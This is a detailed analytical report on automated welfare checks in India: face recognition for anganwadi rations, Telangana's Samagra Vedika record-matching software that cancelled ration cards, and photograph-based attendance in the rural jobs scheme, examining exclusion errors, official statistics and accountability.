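After a failed match, the worker can try again in better light, visit the woman at home or ask her to come back the next day. Even if she knows the woman, she cannot override the app to release the food. Shalu, a worker in Delhi, said that workers used to be able to verify people manually and that the new version left "no room for flexibility".

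Shalu once overrode the system for a woman who had just given birth and whose face had changed. Shalu went to her home three times after work, and the match failed each time. She then gave the woman the food and entered it by hand, "hoping my supervisor understands". It was probably the right decision, but she had no authority to make it. If her supervisor had objected, Shalu would have had to answer for a missing record, whereas a worker who had sent the woman away would have had to explain only a low total.

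In Jharkhand, Shyamla Devi said that twelve children had disappeared from her centre's list in the app. One of them, four-year-old Ruhi, cannot get an Aadhaar number because the government does not recognise the birth certificate from the private hospital where she was born. The programme's rules allow her to use her mother's number instead, but her mother's face no longer matches the photograph. Devi overrides the app and feeds all twelve by stretching food for 30 children to cover 42, which leaves less for the others. Food budgets can be tight even without extra children. At a centre in Bihar, the budget allows six rupees for an egg that costs eight.

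A worker can share out a pot of rice this way more easily than packets that the app counts by name. But even cooked food may become harder to share. In a message that Rizwan quotes, one supervisor told workers to stop feeding children aged three to six without face recognition, and warned that future supplies would depend on the number of people authenticated. Decode printed a recreation of the message, so readers cannot inspect the original. If supervisors carry out the threat, feeding an unmatched child will leave the centre with less food for everyone else, much as unrecorded sales reduced a Jharkhand dealer's next delivery.

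Many villagers do not realise how little the worker can decide. "They think we are keeping the ration," Neelam said. The main union federation told the ministry that a beneficiary's husband in Uttar Pradesh had beaten a worker unconscious in June 2025 while she was trying to complete an e-KYC.

### Pay, phones, training and time

Anganwadi workers receive an honorarium of Rs 9,000 to Rs 15,000 a month, often late. Anna, a 59-year-old worker in Jharkhand, gets Rs 10,500. To correct failed checks, she takes women to an office 12 kilometres away, where the mobile signal is strong enough for verification. These trips cost her nearly Rs 1,000 a month, almost a tenth of her income.

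The government says it has given workers smartphones and pays Rs 2,000 a year for internet access. Workers told Rizwan that the official phones had stopped working years ago and that many had bought their own. They said mobile data cost about Rs 300 a month, or Rs 3,600 a year.

Decode also surveyed 163 workers, who reported that each attempt at a match took more than three minutes. At that speed, scanning forty women would take over two hours even if every first attempt succeeded. Difficult faces take much longer. Rizwan describes a scan that lasted nearly ten minutes, and a worker told Down To Earth that one person could take twenty. Many of the workers surveyed said they spent three extra hours a day on the system, and two-thirds said it made their work harder. Frustrated workers may have been more willing to answer, so these shares may not hold for the whole workforce. But workers also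 have to teach preschool and make home visits, and one with a queue at the door has good reason to stop after the second or third attempt.

According to the Ministry of Women and Child Development's *Digital Technologies in ICDS Scheme* (2025), a written answer to Parliament, the government had trained 895,814 workers by the end of November 2025. That was about 64 per cent of the workforce, five months after the check became compulsory. Neelam said that nobody had taught her how to get a face to match. Better training would help workers deal with poor lighting and camera angles. It would have helped Renu less, because her worker also needed to know what other proof of identity she could accept, and the app offered no alternative at that time.

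### Targets that reward removing people

In March 2025 the ministry asked states to register every beneficiary for face recognition by the 25th. Metro Vaartha's *Face authentication to be made mandatory for Anganwadi beneficiaries* quotes the ministry's letter, which said states would benefit from a planned revision of the programme's cost norms only if they implemented face recognition. Uttar Pradesh then set a target of 100 per cent coverage by 1 July 2025, according to The Week's *OTP face recognition for take-home ration to be rolled out across UP* (2025). The union federation's general secretary, A.R. Sindhu, said the risk to this money led state officials to threaten to dismiss workers when face recognition failed "for any reason".

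Workers told Rizwan that supervisors pressed them to show "100% FRS completion" on the government dashboard (FRS is the face recognition system). They said supervisors often told them to remove people who repeatedly failed the face check, at least three or four women per centre, and to enrol others who could pass. Shyamla Devi said she had been told to remove at least four children because their mothers' faces did not match. At Neelam's centre, three pregnant women and five breastfeeding mothers had lost their places.

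Several workers shared messages that urged them to clear pending cases and warned of disciplinary action. The evidence that workers were told to remove people is weaker, because it consists only of their own accounts, although workers at different centres gave similar ones. Rizwan calculates that more than a million women could be affected if one centre in ten had failures like Neelam's, but nobody has measured how many centres do.

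A supervisor might give such an order because deleting unmatched women from the list can raise a centre's score more than helping them does. Suppose a centre has 50 women on its list and 46 of them match, so the dashboard shows 92 per cent. If the worker spends a week helping the other four update their photographs, and two succeed, it shows 96 per cent. If she deletes all four, it shows 100 per cent the same afternoon. The four women are then wrongly denied rations, and no pending case remains to prompt anyone to look again.

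Some women also drop off the list because they stop coming. Many Jharkhand centres had received no food for two months, but workers still asked women to come in and be scanned. Workers said the system removes people who miss scans for a long time, although the scheme's rules do not explicitly require regular scans to remain eligible. A woman who stays away while there is no food can therefore lose her rations once deliveries resume.

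### Other documents, with a supervisor's approval

Nearly 10,000 anganwadi workers protested in Karnataka in December 2025, and some unions challenged the system in the Bombay High Court. Ministry officials met a delegation from Karnataka on 3 December and promised to accept other identity documents.

An update on 11 February 2026 partly fulfilled that promise. For pregnant and breastfeeding women, the worker can now upload a voter card, bank passbook, passport or ration card. The woman's name enters the system only after the worker's supervisor verifies and approves the document. For babies under six months, the app accepts proof of identity besides the mother's Aadhaar number, but a father or guardian who registers a baby with his own Aadhaar number must complete e-KYC and face capture.

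This is an improvement for someone like Renu, because she can use a voter card without her husband's phone. An official can also now decide her case, whereas before she could only keep trying. But the decision has moved from the worker who knows her to an official who may know only the document. If a supervisor oversees 25 centres and each sends two women's documents a month, she has 50 to check on top of her other duties, and each woman goes without rations until the supervisor reaches her file. Rizwan mentions no deadline for approval and no provision for rations in the meantime.

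The supervisor is also responsible for the completion figures, so the update's effect depends partly on how the ministry counts approvals. If an approved woman counts as complete on the dashboard, the supervisor has a reason to approve quickly, perhaps without looking at the document. If the woman counts as unmatched, each approval makes the supervisor's figures worse.

Rizwan concludes that the new route still involves face recognition and does not solve the basic problem. A document may get a woman onto the list, but the system may still fail to match her face when she comes to collect the food. Preeti gave birth in December and was still missing from the system when the investigation appeared in March. In October 2026 a national convention on children's right to food was still demanding access to children's entitlements without Aadhaar, according to Free Press Journal's *Anganwadi, ASHA,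 Midday Meal Workers Seek Labour Rights*.

### The ministry's case

The ministry argues that the app makes the work easier and that people who have difficulty with the check have other help. The Press Information Bureau's *Poshan Tracker* (2026), a government factsheet, says that workers previously had to keep 11 registers by hand. Replacing them would save much time. But many workers use the app and still keep paper registers. Scroll, an Indian news site, counts nine registers rather than 11, and found from the app's own website that only 66 of 780 districts had given up all of them. Shyamla Devi still keeps her paper registers because the app crashes.

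Offline matching lets the monthly comparison go ahead without a signal, and the worker can upload the record within five days. It does not help when the first password cannot reach a phone with no reception, or when a woman's face has changed and no longer matches. The ministry has also allowed registered women who cannot come to the centre to nominate someone else to collect their food. This should help women in late pregnancy or just after birth, who previously depended on a home visit, but women who cannot complete registration cannot nominate anyone.

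A helpline, 1515, takes complaints from 9 am to 6 pm in 17 languages, and workers can also file tickets in the app. Preeti and other women who had lost rations told Rizwan they had never heard of the helpline, and most of the workers Decode interviewed did not know about the tickets. The ministry's 2025 answer to Parliament describes the helpline as a service for workers' grievances. Its records do not separate workers' complaints from beneficiaries', so they cannot show how many women asked for their food back or how many got it.

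The argument about fraud is harder to assess. A face match would make it more difficult for a worker to record a ration for an absent woman and sell the packet. But the ministry has published no estimate of how much food went missing before the check or how much the check has saved, and it did not introduce the check in a way that allowed a comparison like the Jharkhand trial. Reetika Khera, who surveyed Jharkhand's ration shops in 2017, told Rizwan that there is no rigorous evidence of the scale of diversion.

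### What the official figures count

The ministry has released several completion rates for take-home rations. The counts below are in millions of people.

| Date | Eligible | Completed | What "completed" means | Official rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2025 | 49.1 | 36.9 | e-KYC and face capture | 75.12% |
| December 2025 | 47.3 | 27.9 | received rations through face recognition | 52.68% |
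| June 2026 | 43.7 | 42.8 | e-KYC and face matching | 97.87% |

The August row comes from News Nation's *Face capturing, e-KYC completed for 75.12 per cent of eligible beneficiaries*, and the June row from Kashmir Life's *98.30 Per Cent e-KYC, Face Matching Achieved in Jammu Kashmir*. Madhukalya's *2.79 crore anganwadi kids avail benefits of Take-Home Ration scheme* attributes the December figures to the ministry. The 27.9 million people who received rations are 59 per cent of 47.3 million, so the official 52.68 per cent must be based on a different total. Madhukalya also describes all 27.9 million as children, while Rizwan treats them as beneficiaries of every kind.

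Rizwan's claim that nearly half of those eligible had been "locked out" by the end of 2025 is based on a count of people whose rations went through face recognition. Those not counted include people who received food on a manual entry like Shalu's, women who did not come, and women whose centres had nothing to give. Some of the others did lose food because of a failed match, but the count cannot show how many.

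The figure that rose to 97.87 per cent counts people who have completed e-KYC and face matching, not people who receive rations. The ministry says e-KYC happens only once, so a woman can complete the process in March and fail a monthly match in May. In December, 45.1 million people had completed the process, 17 million more than had received rations through the system.

The rate rose partly because the number of eligible people fell. Between August 2025 and June 2026 it fell by 5.4 million, and the number of completed cases rose by 5.9 million. If the eligible total had stayed at its August level, the June rate would have been 87 per cent. The fall may be innocent, since children outgrow the programme, officials may have removed duplicates, and the June figure covers only "active" beneficiaries. But the rate would also rise if workers had deleted women who kept failing the face check, and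 the published totals do not show how much each cause contributed.

In June 2026, 932,322 active beneficiaries remained unmatched, according to South First's *Poshan Tracker* (2026). The number denied food could be lower, because some of them may have received it by another route, or higher, because the figure excludes Renu and others whose names workers had removed. Such removals could also distort comparisons between states. Karnataka reported 99.94 per cent of beneficiaries matched, with 1,504 unmatched out of 2.3 million, while Kerala reported 90.91 per cent. Karnataka may have run the check better, but a state that deleted its difficult cases would also report a higher rate than one that kept them on the list.

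Two opposition MPs, Priyanka Gandhi Vadra and Mansoor Ali Khan, asked the ministry how many people had received their food late or not at all because of the app, face recognition, e-KYC or passwords. The ministry replied with the 97.87 per cent figure and a description of the offline mode, the nominee option, the helpline and the training, but did not give Parliament the number they had asked for. Khan said he would ask again in the next session.

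The legal scholars Kishwar and Goyal (2026), in *Automating Exclusion*, want the government to publish refusal rates and the outcomes of complaints, and to suspend compulsory face recognition wherever it excludes people in need. The refusal figures would need to include deletions from the list, with the reason for each. Otherwise, if the system refused a woman in March and a worker deleted her from the list in April, her removal would lower the refusal rate for May.

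## Ration cards cancelled by linked databases in Telangana

In Telangana, a state in southern India, the official handling a case could overrule the state's software if it marked a family as too well off for a ration card, provided he gave reasons and evidence. Anganwadi workers had no such power. But the software tested eligibility rather than identity, so a family could lose its grain because of an entry in the car registry even if all its neighbours knew who they were.

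According to Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024), an investigation for Al Jazeera, Posidex Technologies built the software, Samagra Vedika, in 2016 to help the Hyderabad police profile people of interest. The state tried it on ration cards the same year and had extended it to most welfare schemes by 2018. It searches as many as 30 government databases for signs that a family is ineligible. To qualify, a family must earn less than Rs 150,000 a year in the countryside or Rs 200,000 in a city. It can't own a four-wheeled vehicle or a business such as a shop or petrol pump, and no member may have a regular job.

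Officials used to decide after visiting applicants and examining their documents. The rules still required physical verification after 2016, but officials now had to look up the system's result before making their own decision.

### How the software joins two people

Departments record people in different ways, so one man may be "N Radha Murali Krishna" in one database and "N Radha Muralee Krishna" in another. A program that looked only for exact matches would not link the two records. Entity resolution is a technique for estimating which records refer to the same person despite such differences.

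Amnesty International, which tried to audit the system, says the software matches records in three stages. It first cleans the records and groups likely matches, because Telangana had more than 380 million records and comparing all of the roughly 72 quadrillion possible pairs would take too long. It then scores the similarity of each pair within a group and treats the pair as a match if the score passes a threshold. Finally, it gathers the matching records into one profile per person. The exact design is secret, but a presentation the state gave to the World Bank suggests that the software compares names and addresses, as well as date of birth, phone number and father's name where a database has them.

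In an invented example of how this can go wrong, the software gives the name 50 per cent of the weight, the address 30 per cent and the date of birth 20 per cent, and accepts any pair of records that scores at least 0.80.

| Field | Ration record | Vehicle record | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mohan Rao | Mohan Kumar Rao | 0.8 |
| Address | 12 Gandhi Nagar, Warangal | 21 Gandhi Nagar, Warangal | 0.9 |
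| Date of birth | 4 March 1961 | missing | not compared |

The two records belong to neighbours. With no birth date to compare, the software divides the score by the remaining weight: (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.9) ÷ 0.8 = 0.84. It accepts the match and adds the neighbour's car to Mohan Rao's profile. The missing birth date raised the score, because if the vehicle record had contained the other man's birth date, the similarity for that field would have been zero and the total 0.67.

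Raising the threshold to 0.85 would stop the system from matching the neighbours' records. But it would also miss the match between two records of a man who does own a car, has moved house and scores 0.82, so he would keep a ration card he isn't entitled to. The government has said that its technology "never misses the right match" and also produces the fewest false positives. A system can do both only if people can be distinguished almost perfectly by name and address, which isn't the case in Telangana.

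One member's car disqualifies the whole household under the eligibility rules, which makes each false match more damaging. If the software falsely matched 1 per cent of people, at random, to a car or a job, it would wrongly disqualify nearly 5 per cent of five-person households. A correct match can also be misleading, for example if the registry still lists a car the family sold years ago.

A reviewer could catch most of these mistakes if he had the vehicle's registration number and the owner's full details. If he is told only that the family owns a four-wheeler, he has no details to compare with the family's, and he would have to visit the family to check.

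### Bismillah Bee and the second reason

Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow, peels garlic for a living and shares three rooms in a Hyderabad slum with 12 relatives. Her ration card had entitled her and her husband to as much as 12 kilograms of rice at Rs 1 a kilogram, compared with a market price of about Rs 40. Officials cancelled the card in 2016. They held her renewal application for four years, then rejected it in 2021, saying she had a four-wheeler.

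Her husband, Syed Ali, pulled a rickshaw, but Samagra Vedika had matched him to a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. During the COVID-19 pandemic, while her husband was dying of mouth cancer, she went from office to office to explain that they had no car. A home visit might have confirmed this, but she told the reporters that no official came.

She eventually found the car's registration number and traced its real owner herself, with help from the Association for Socio-Economic Empowerment of the Marginalised (ASEEM), a non-profit group. The officials accepted that the algorithm had made an error, but said they still could not consider her application because the family's income was over the limit. The investigation found that the income claim was untrue.

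Automation bias does not explain this second refusal, since the officials had already agreed that the software was wrong. They may have believed the income figure or wanted to defend their office's decision. SQ Masood, an activist at ASEEM, thinks the government's priority was to remove as many people as possible from the lists. Without the officials' own account, it is hard to choose between these explanations. Whatever their motive, Bee had disproved the only reason they had given her and then had to start again by contesting a new one.

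The false match explains the refusal in 2021, but the investigation does not establish why officials cancelled the card in 2016. By January 2024 she had gone without rations for more than seven years.

Maher Bee, another Hyderabad woman, applied for a ration card in 2018. Officials rejected her application in 2021 for the same reason, although her family had no car and polio had left her husband unable to drive one. She took the case to the Telangana High Court, which said in November 2023 that she was eligible but would have to wait until the state next issued new cards.

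### The cancellations and the Supreme Court's order

Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million ration cards between 2014 and 2019 and rejected 142,086 new applications, all without notice. A family might find out only when the ration dealer turned them away, and would not know what they had to disprove. The government at first described everyone it had removed as a fraudulent claimant and counted the money as savings, so wrongful denials counted as savings too.

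Masood challenged the cancellations in the public interest. The High Court dismissed his petition in March 2021 because the government had lifted the COVID-19 lockdown. He appealed to the Supreme Court of India, which heard the case on 27 April 2022. In its order from that hearing, *S Q Masood versus State of Telangana & Ors* (2022), the court called the dismissal "cryptic" and put the number of cancelled cards at 1.9 million. Other accounts of the hearing give higher totals, with 2.1 million in Deccan Herald and nearly 2.2 million in Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court seeks report from Telangana Chief Secretary*.

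The state's lawyer argued that the cancellations were part of a nationwide exercise. The judges heard that officials had considered 17 parameters, and said the state should have been more cautious, according to The News Minute. *You Cannot Cancel Before Verification* (Chowdhury, 2022) takes its title from a remark the judges made to the state.

The written order was milder. It told the state to verify in the field every card it had cancelled under central government directives of 2016, and to consider cardholders' complaints without undue delay. The Chief Secretary, the state's most senior civil servant, had to report what field checks officials had made before the cancellations, "if done". The judges did not restore any cards during the checks, so a family whose card had been wrongly cancelled went without rations until an official reached its case.

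### What the recheck found

By July 2022, the latest date with public figures, the state had received 491,899 applications for verification and decided 205,734 of them. It had approved 15,471, which is 7.5% of the applications decided and 3.1% of those received.

| Denominator | Number | 15,471 approvals as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Applications decided | 205,734 | 7.5% |
| Applications received | 491,899 | 3.1% |
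| Cards cancelled | about 1.9 million | 0.8% |

The Court had ordered checks on all the cancelled cards, but the state's figures are for applications, which cover only about a quarter of those cards. If officials checked only the families who applied, about 1.4 million cards were not checked. People who had moved away, given up or never heard of the order would have got nothing from it.

The figures can't support the Pulitzer Center investigation's conclusion that at least 7.5 per cent of the cards were wrongful rejections, a much higher margin of error than the government's claim of under 5 per cent. People who reapplied were not a random sample of those who lost their cards. A family that knew it qualified had a strong reason to apply, while nobody would apply on behalf of a duplicate card or a household whose members had all died. The share of wrongful cancellations would therefore be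 higher among applicants than among all cancelled cards.

Other problems bias the figure in the opposite direction. The state decided the applications itself, and if its officials treated others as they had treated Bismillah Bee, some of the 190,263 applicants they rejected were eligible. Families' circumstances had also changed. A household that qualified in 2022 may have had a member with a regular job when officials cancelled its card in 2017, while others may have lost their cards wrongly but no longer qualified by 2022.

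The percentage is also not specific to Samagra Vedika. Some of the cancellations between 2014 and 2019 came before the software existed, and Masood's lawyer told the Court that others resulted from wrongly entered Aadhaar numbers. Measuring the software's error rate would require visits to a random sample of families, including some that it had passed.

The government said the software linked a vehicle or house to the wrong person in fewer than 5 per cent of "all cases", and said it had corrected most of these errors. This figure has a similar weakness, because the government did not explain what counted as a case. If it meant cancelled cards, 5 per cent would be 95,000 households.

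The recheck shows that the problem affected far more than a few families. In South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024), Jayesh Ranjan, the senior civil servant in the state's IT department, said that the reporters had highlighted "a single case" of a genuine applicant whom the system excluded. But the petition alone listed about ten cases, and the reporters visited three of them and confirmed the false matches. The state itself had approved 15,471 applications eighteen months earlier.

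Ranjan also said that the algorithm's efficiency at filtering out spurious applications had risen from 84 to 95 per cent. This figure appears to measure the share of ineligible applicants the system stops. It does not show how many eligible people the system refuses, since a system that rejected every application would score 100 per cent.

### Did automation curb corruption?

The government's best argument is that human review was worse. Ranjan said that in-person verification had been "based on the discretion of officials, opaque and misused and led to corruption", and that Samagra Vedika had replaced it with a transparent and accountable method.

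*Implementation of Aasara Pensions as a DBT Scheme*, part of a report by India's Comptroller and Auditor General, examined Telangana's pensions for poor and disabled people between 2018 and 2021. Local officials were supposed to verify each applicant. In a sample of 960 pensions, the auditors found that 312, or 33 per cent, had no verification report, and 202 had no application. In 38 cases, local officials used their own fingerprints to withdraw the pensions of people who had died, abusing a state arrangement that let them collect money for pensioners whose fingerprints did not work.

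These findings justify more checking, including by computer. The auditors recommended linking the pension system to other departments' databases, and an automatic comparison with death records could have stopped payments to dead people. They also recommended regular surveys that properly verify eligibility. A third of the sampled pensions had no report showing that anyone had examined the applicant. A database match does not provide that examination, which was also missing in Bismillah Bee's case.

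The audit also gives reason to doubt that better data leaves officials less room for discretion. The pension department had identified 280,224 people for exclusion because its records showed excess land, a vehicle, a job or another pension, but it was still paying 180,297 of them in March 2021. The department told the auditors that it had given its pensioners' details to Samagra Vedika in 2019, but it did not explain why it had not acted on these cases. Officials thus ignored a long list of suspected inclusion errors in the pension scheme, although a database match had been enough for officials to refuse people rice. The audit does not establish whether the reason was bribery, politics or neglect.

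Software can also move discretion to more senior officials. In January 2020 the state switched off new pension approvals in its software. In September it temporarily switched them back on for three districts, which the government called a special case. This allowed 36,690 people there to start receiving pensions, while 98,987 eligible people across the state kept waiting. Village officials had no power to make this choice, and applicants could not see that anyone had made it.

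Samagra Vedika removed customers from the ration list but did not check what dealers did with the grain, so it could not detect some of the corruption. Maher Bee told the reporters that she bought ration rice at Rs 10 a kilogram from dealers who had siphoned it off.

The second half of Ranjan's claim, that the new method is transparent and accountable, is much weaker. The state cancelled cards without notice. Its IT department refused a request for the source code and data formats, saying Posidex had "rights over" them. Amnesty International then planned to test EntityMatch, the company's general matching product, with invented records, but gave up because access cost too much. Ranjan said that several departments had checked samples and found "very high levels of accuracy", but neither the state nor the company has published data that would let anyone verify this. Masood said that people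 could once get answers from local officials, but "now the officials just don't know".

A real concern about corruption would also justify recording and inspecting overrides, since an official who can clear Bismillah Bee could also take a bribe to clear a car owner. But the auditors wanted the state to hold officials responsible for failing to remove ineligible pensioners promptly, which would give them more reason to refuse.

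### Who answered for the errors

Published accounts of the case name no official or company that faced a penalty, and the Supreme Court's 2022 order imposed none. Tapasya, Sambhav and Joshi (2024) wrote in *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in Telangana*, a summary of their Al Jazeera investigation, that the state government knew of the blunder but did not fix it. Masood's petition was still before the Supreme Court at the time.

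It was difficult to hold anyone responsible because the work was divided between officials who had not matched the records and a company, Posidex, that had not cancelled the cards. When Masood asked about the system's accuracy, the civil supplies department, which issues ration cards, told him that the IT department did the matching. He also went to Posidex but did not get a satisfactory answer. In court, the state pointed to the nationwide exercise. But the central Ministry of Consumer Affairs, Food & Public Distribution has told Parliament that states are responsible for identifying ineligible cards, and that it advised them to verify properly.

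### New cards and the plan for a unified profile

A new state government took office in December 2023 and kept Samagra Vedika. In January 2024 it was using the system to screen applications for new ration cards, according to South First. Ranjan said that officials carried out "personalised verifications" when the system overlooked a genuine beneficiary, but they can do so only if somebody notices the mistake.

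Under guidelines that Telangana Today describes, a revenue inspector checks each applicant for a new card and makes a recommendation, a second official reviews it, and the file then goes to the district supply officer. But on 2 July 2025 the state's food minister told district heads to finish verifying all eligible applications by 13 July, the day before a public ceremony to hand out cards, according to South First's *CM Revanth Reddy to launch statewide ration card distribution on 14 July* (2025). The state had received more than 2.8 million applications that year, according to Murthy's *Telangana* (2025). Such a deadline favours database searches over home visits, which take much longer.

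In August 2026 the chief minister, A. Revanth Reddy, launched smart ration cards with QR codes for 10.5 million families, according to Hindustan Times' *Telangana CM Reddy launches smart ration cards for 10.5 million families* (2026). A larger change may follow, as in May he had ordered officials to create a single card for every citizen, with an AI-based profile that covers all welfare benefits. News On AIR's *Telangana CM orders officials to create “one stop multi purpose Unified Card* (2026) says this profile "will eliminate human interface in the welfare delivery process". Neither that report nor Deccan Chronicle's *Revanth Moots AI-Based Unified Card For Citizens In Telangana* mentions Samagra Vedika, so it is unclear whether the new profile will use the same matching software.

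Deccan Chronicle reports that the profile will also help identify ineligible people, and that the chief minister wants every death certificate sent automatically to the pension database so that officials can act at once. This would help stop local officials from drawing dead people's pensions. But if the software matched a certificate to a living pensioner with a similar name, her payments could stop before anyone visited her.

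## Checking attendance photographs by hand in India's rural jobs scheme

Telangana replaced home visits with a database search. In July 2025, by contrast, India's Ministry of Rural Development told officials to check by hand the photographs that an app had been collecting as proof of attendance in the rural jobs scheme.

The scheme operated under the Mahatma Gandhi National Rural Employment Guarantee Act (MGNREGA) of 2005, which guaranteed rural households up to 100 days of paid manual work a year. In financial year 2025–26 it employed 66.6 million people in the larger states and paid them an average of Rs 267 a day, according to *Declining Employment and Earnings Under MGNREGA in FY 2025–26* (2026) by LibTech India, a research group that tracks the scheme.

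### Two photographs a day

Until 2022 a worksite supervisor, known as a mate, recorded each day's attendance on a paper sheet called a muster roll, which workers could inspect. The National Mobile Monitoring System (NMMS), an app launched in 2021, became compulsory in May 2022, and the rules extended it to nearly all worksites from January 2023. The mate photographs the workers at the start and end of the day, and the app adds the time and location. Where there is no signal, she can take the pictures offline and upload them later.

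A false photograph can lead to an inclusion error, where an absent person is paid, while a missing one can lead to a wrongful denial of wages to someone who did the work. In its early years the app did little to prevent either. In June 2024 a workers' union in Rajasthan found the same picture of a green bush, instead of people, on several attendance sheets. According to BOOM's *Digital Divide and Corruption*, the union had also found photographs of cows and ceilings.

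The ministry acknowledged the problem in a letter to the states on 8 July 2025. Down to Earth's *Rural ministry backtracks on digital-first attendance system for MGNREGS workers* lists the abuses it described:

- photographs that had nothing to do with the work
- photographs of existing photographs
- a different number of workers on site from the number recorded
- a different mix of men and women from the one recorded
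- the same photograph on several attendance sheets
- morning and afternoon photographs that did not match
- no afternoon photograph at all

The app was supposed to stop a mate from recording attendance if the previous afternoon's photograph was missing. Some users got round this by deleting and reinstalling the app.

Even a careful check of the photographs would miss some fraud, because a photograph can show the assigned workers at the right site even if they didn't do the work. In Gambhirpur, a village in Bihar, officials assigned a group of men to dig a field, but an excavator did the job the night before. One of the men told BOOM that officials then photographed the group at the site for the app and paid them nothing.

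### The order to check every photograph

The ministry ordered checks at four levels. Village councils had to verify every photograph each day. Blocks, which are subdivisions of districts, had to cross-check 20 per cent, districts 10 per cent and states 5 per cent. Chakradhar Buddha, a researcher at LibTech India, wrote in The Wire that officials also had to store the images for at least a year or until a social audit, a public check of the scheme's records.

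The same letter tied wages more closely to the photographs. A worker with two photographs could receive a full day's wage, while one photograph would earn half and none would earn nothing. Buddha objected that the scheme pays by the task, so someone who had finished the whole task could still lose half the wage because an upload failed.

Checking uploaded photographs mainly catches inclusion errors. A reviewer can see that a photograph shows a bush instead of workers, but can't see a worker whose photograph never uploaded. To find that mistake, the reviewer needs other evidence, such as a paper register or the mate's account. The ministry asked mates to submit a screenshot or a ticket number when the app failed. Workers could look up their photographs on the scheme's website for 15 days, but few had the smartphone or the skills to do so.

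Reviewers also need the power to change the attendance sheet, which previously only the head of the district administration could do. According to Vaid ICS Lucknow's *The National Mobile Monitoring System (NMMS)* (2025), a study note from an exam-coaching college, the letter extended that power to village councils and blocks, provided they used it before officials drew up the wage bill. This would be useful, since a council can correct a mistake far sooner than a district office can. But the ministry was also planning to calculate wages automatically from the uploaded images, and it is unclear whether a council could then restore the pay of someone who had no image.

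Officials with the power to restore attendance can also ask for money to do it. In one village, about 150 workers lost their attendance because the app failed, and local officials asked them for a lump sum to restore it, according to The Wire's *NMMS Didn’t End Corruption in MGNREGA*, by Buddha and Venkateswarlu Kuruva. If their account is right, the officials could have corrected the error without charge.

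### Four hours of photographs in 40 minutes

The ministry told states to set up monitoring cells with existing staff. Buddha found no provision in the order for extra staff, training or equipment. The ministry told Parliament that it trained people whenever states asked, but this training was in how to use the app, which takes a different skill from spotting a photograph of a photograph.

Some councils were already understaffed before the order. In Kerala, India's national auditor, the CAG, found that none of the village councils it examined had engaged mates, who were supposed to supervise the work and record attendance. In Rajasthan, it found unfilled posts and weak oversight between 2019 and 2024, the newspaper Mathrubhumi reports.

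In an invented example, a busy village council has 40 attendance sheets a day, each with two photographs, and a clerk needs three minutes to check each photograph properly. The clerk opens the sheet, counts the people, compares the numbers of men and women with the names, looks for the same picture elsewhere and records the result. Checking all 80 photographs takes 240 minutes, or half a working day. Checks at the other levels add to this total.

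| Level | Share checked | Photographs from this council | Minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village council | 100% | 80 | 240 |
| Block | 20% | 16 | 48 |
| District | 10% | 8 | 24 |
| State | 5% | 4 | 12 |

A block office with 30 equally busy councils would need 24 hours of staff time a day, which is three people doing nothing else.

Most councils have much less to check. LibTech India counts 2.1 billion days of work in 2025–26, and the Press Information Bureau reports 267,940 village councils and equivalent bodies. Over 300 working days, that is about 26 workers per council per day. If a sheet holds ten names, the average council has three sheets a day, which take 18 minutes to check. But Kerala has only 941 councils, and the same calculation gives each of them 276 workers a day, or about 28 sheets and 168 minutes of checking. Work is also concentrated between April and June. The order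 set the same rule for all councils, although it was feasible in many places and unrealistic in the busiest ones.

Suppose the clerk has only 40 minutes to check 80 photographs, eight of which are false. Two of the false ones show bushes, and six show people standing in for absent workers. The clerk can examine 13 photographs properly and leave the rest unopened, or he can give each one 30 seconds. If he picks the 13 at random, he will find about one false photograph on average. If he glances at all 80, he will find the two bushes but probably miss the six stand-ins, a catch rate of 25 per cent.

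Neither result is good, but the council can report that it has verified 100 per cent of its photographs only if the clerk looks at them quickly. If he does 13 checks well, he has to report that he missed the target. A rule that counts photographs opened therefore pushes a clerk who is short of time towards rubber-stamping.

Software could do part of this job. The clerk would have to compare 3,160 pairs of pictures to find every repeat by eye, whereas a program can find identical files in seconds. Two separate photographs of the same bush would be harder for a program to match.

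A village clerk may recognise the stand-ins, which gives him an advantage over software and higher officials. But he also works for the body that runs many of the worksites, so he may know about the fraud or profit from it. The higher levels are more independent but see fewer photographs. If each level sampled at random and separately, a false photograph that the village had approved would have about a 32 per cent chance of reaching at least one more reviewer.

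### Who paid for a mistake

The ministry blamed poor monitoring at state, district and block level, but it directed its explicit threat of "strict disciplinary action" over missing afternoon photographs at field staff. Staff could lose their jobs over attendance records. In Raichur, a district of Karnataka, the district council removed two contract workers on 14 July 2025 over records from that April and May. The Week's *Two contractual staff removed on charges of attendance fraud in MGNREGA Scheme* (2025) reports that an inquiry found irregularities in at least 176 attendance sheets covering 1,489 workers. The pair, who admitted to errors, had marked absent people as present, and the same person appeared on several sheets.

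The inquiry is good evidence that people can find this kind of fraud in the photographs if they have time to look. But it took place weeks or months after the work, and the report mentions no penalty for anyone who had approved the sheets.

When a photograph was missing, the worker lost pay, whoever was at fault. An alliance of workers' groups, the NREGA Sangharsh Morcha, called this "administrative cruelty", according to Counterview's *NREGA Sangharsh Morcha demands rollback of NMMS App, restoration of workers’ rights* (2025). None of the accounts of the letter describes a penalty for an official who leaves a genuine worker unpaid. A cautious official would therefore reject a doubtful photograph, or avoid the decision by not opening a worksite. Buddha writes that officials in the Nallamala forest in southern India stopped offering work because they feared having to answer for wages the app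 had failed to record.

### The ministry's defence

An opposition MP, Imran Masood, asked how many workers had been unable to mark their attendance. The Ministry of Rural Development replied in a written answer of 29 July, *Discrepancies in NMMS App* (2025), that no loss of work or wages due to the app had come to its notice. It said that attendance could be captured offline and that block officials could now grant exemptions in exceptional cases without referring them to the district. It also said the app sped up payment because officials could draw up wage lists the same day.

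The exemption is a real fallback, and quicker wage lists would matter to people who often wait weeks for their money. The claim about lost wages is weaker. The ministry counted 95 complaints about the app on the government's central grievance portal, 47 of them from Bihar, and had closed 57 of the 95. So few complaints could mean that the app rarely failed, or that labourers without smartphones rarely use a national complaints portal. If officials in Nallamala stopped offering work, labourers there would also have had no lost wages to report.

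The ministry also said there were no reported discrepancies between the app and paper attendance sheets. Three weeks earlier it had told the states that the app's records did not match the people on site. Both statements could be true, because the app's records can't be checked against paper sheets where mates no longer keep them.

### Were the photographs checked?

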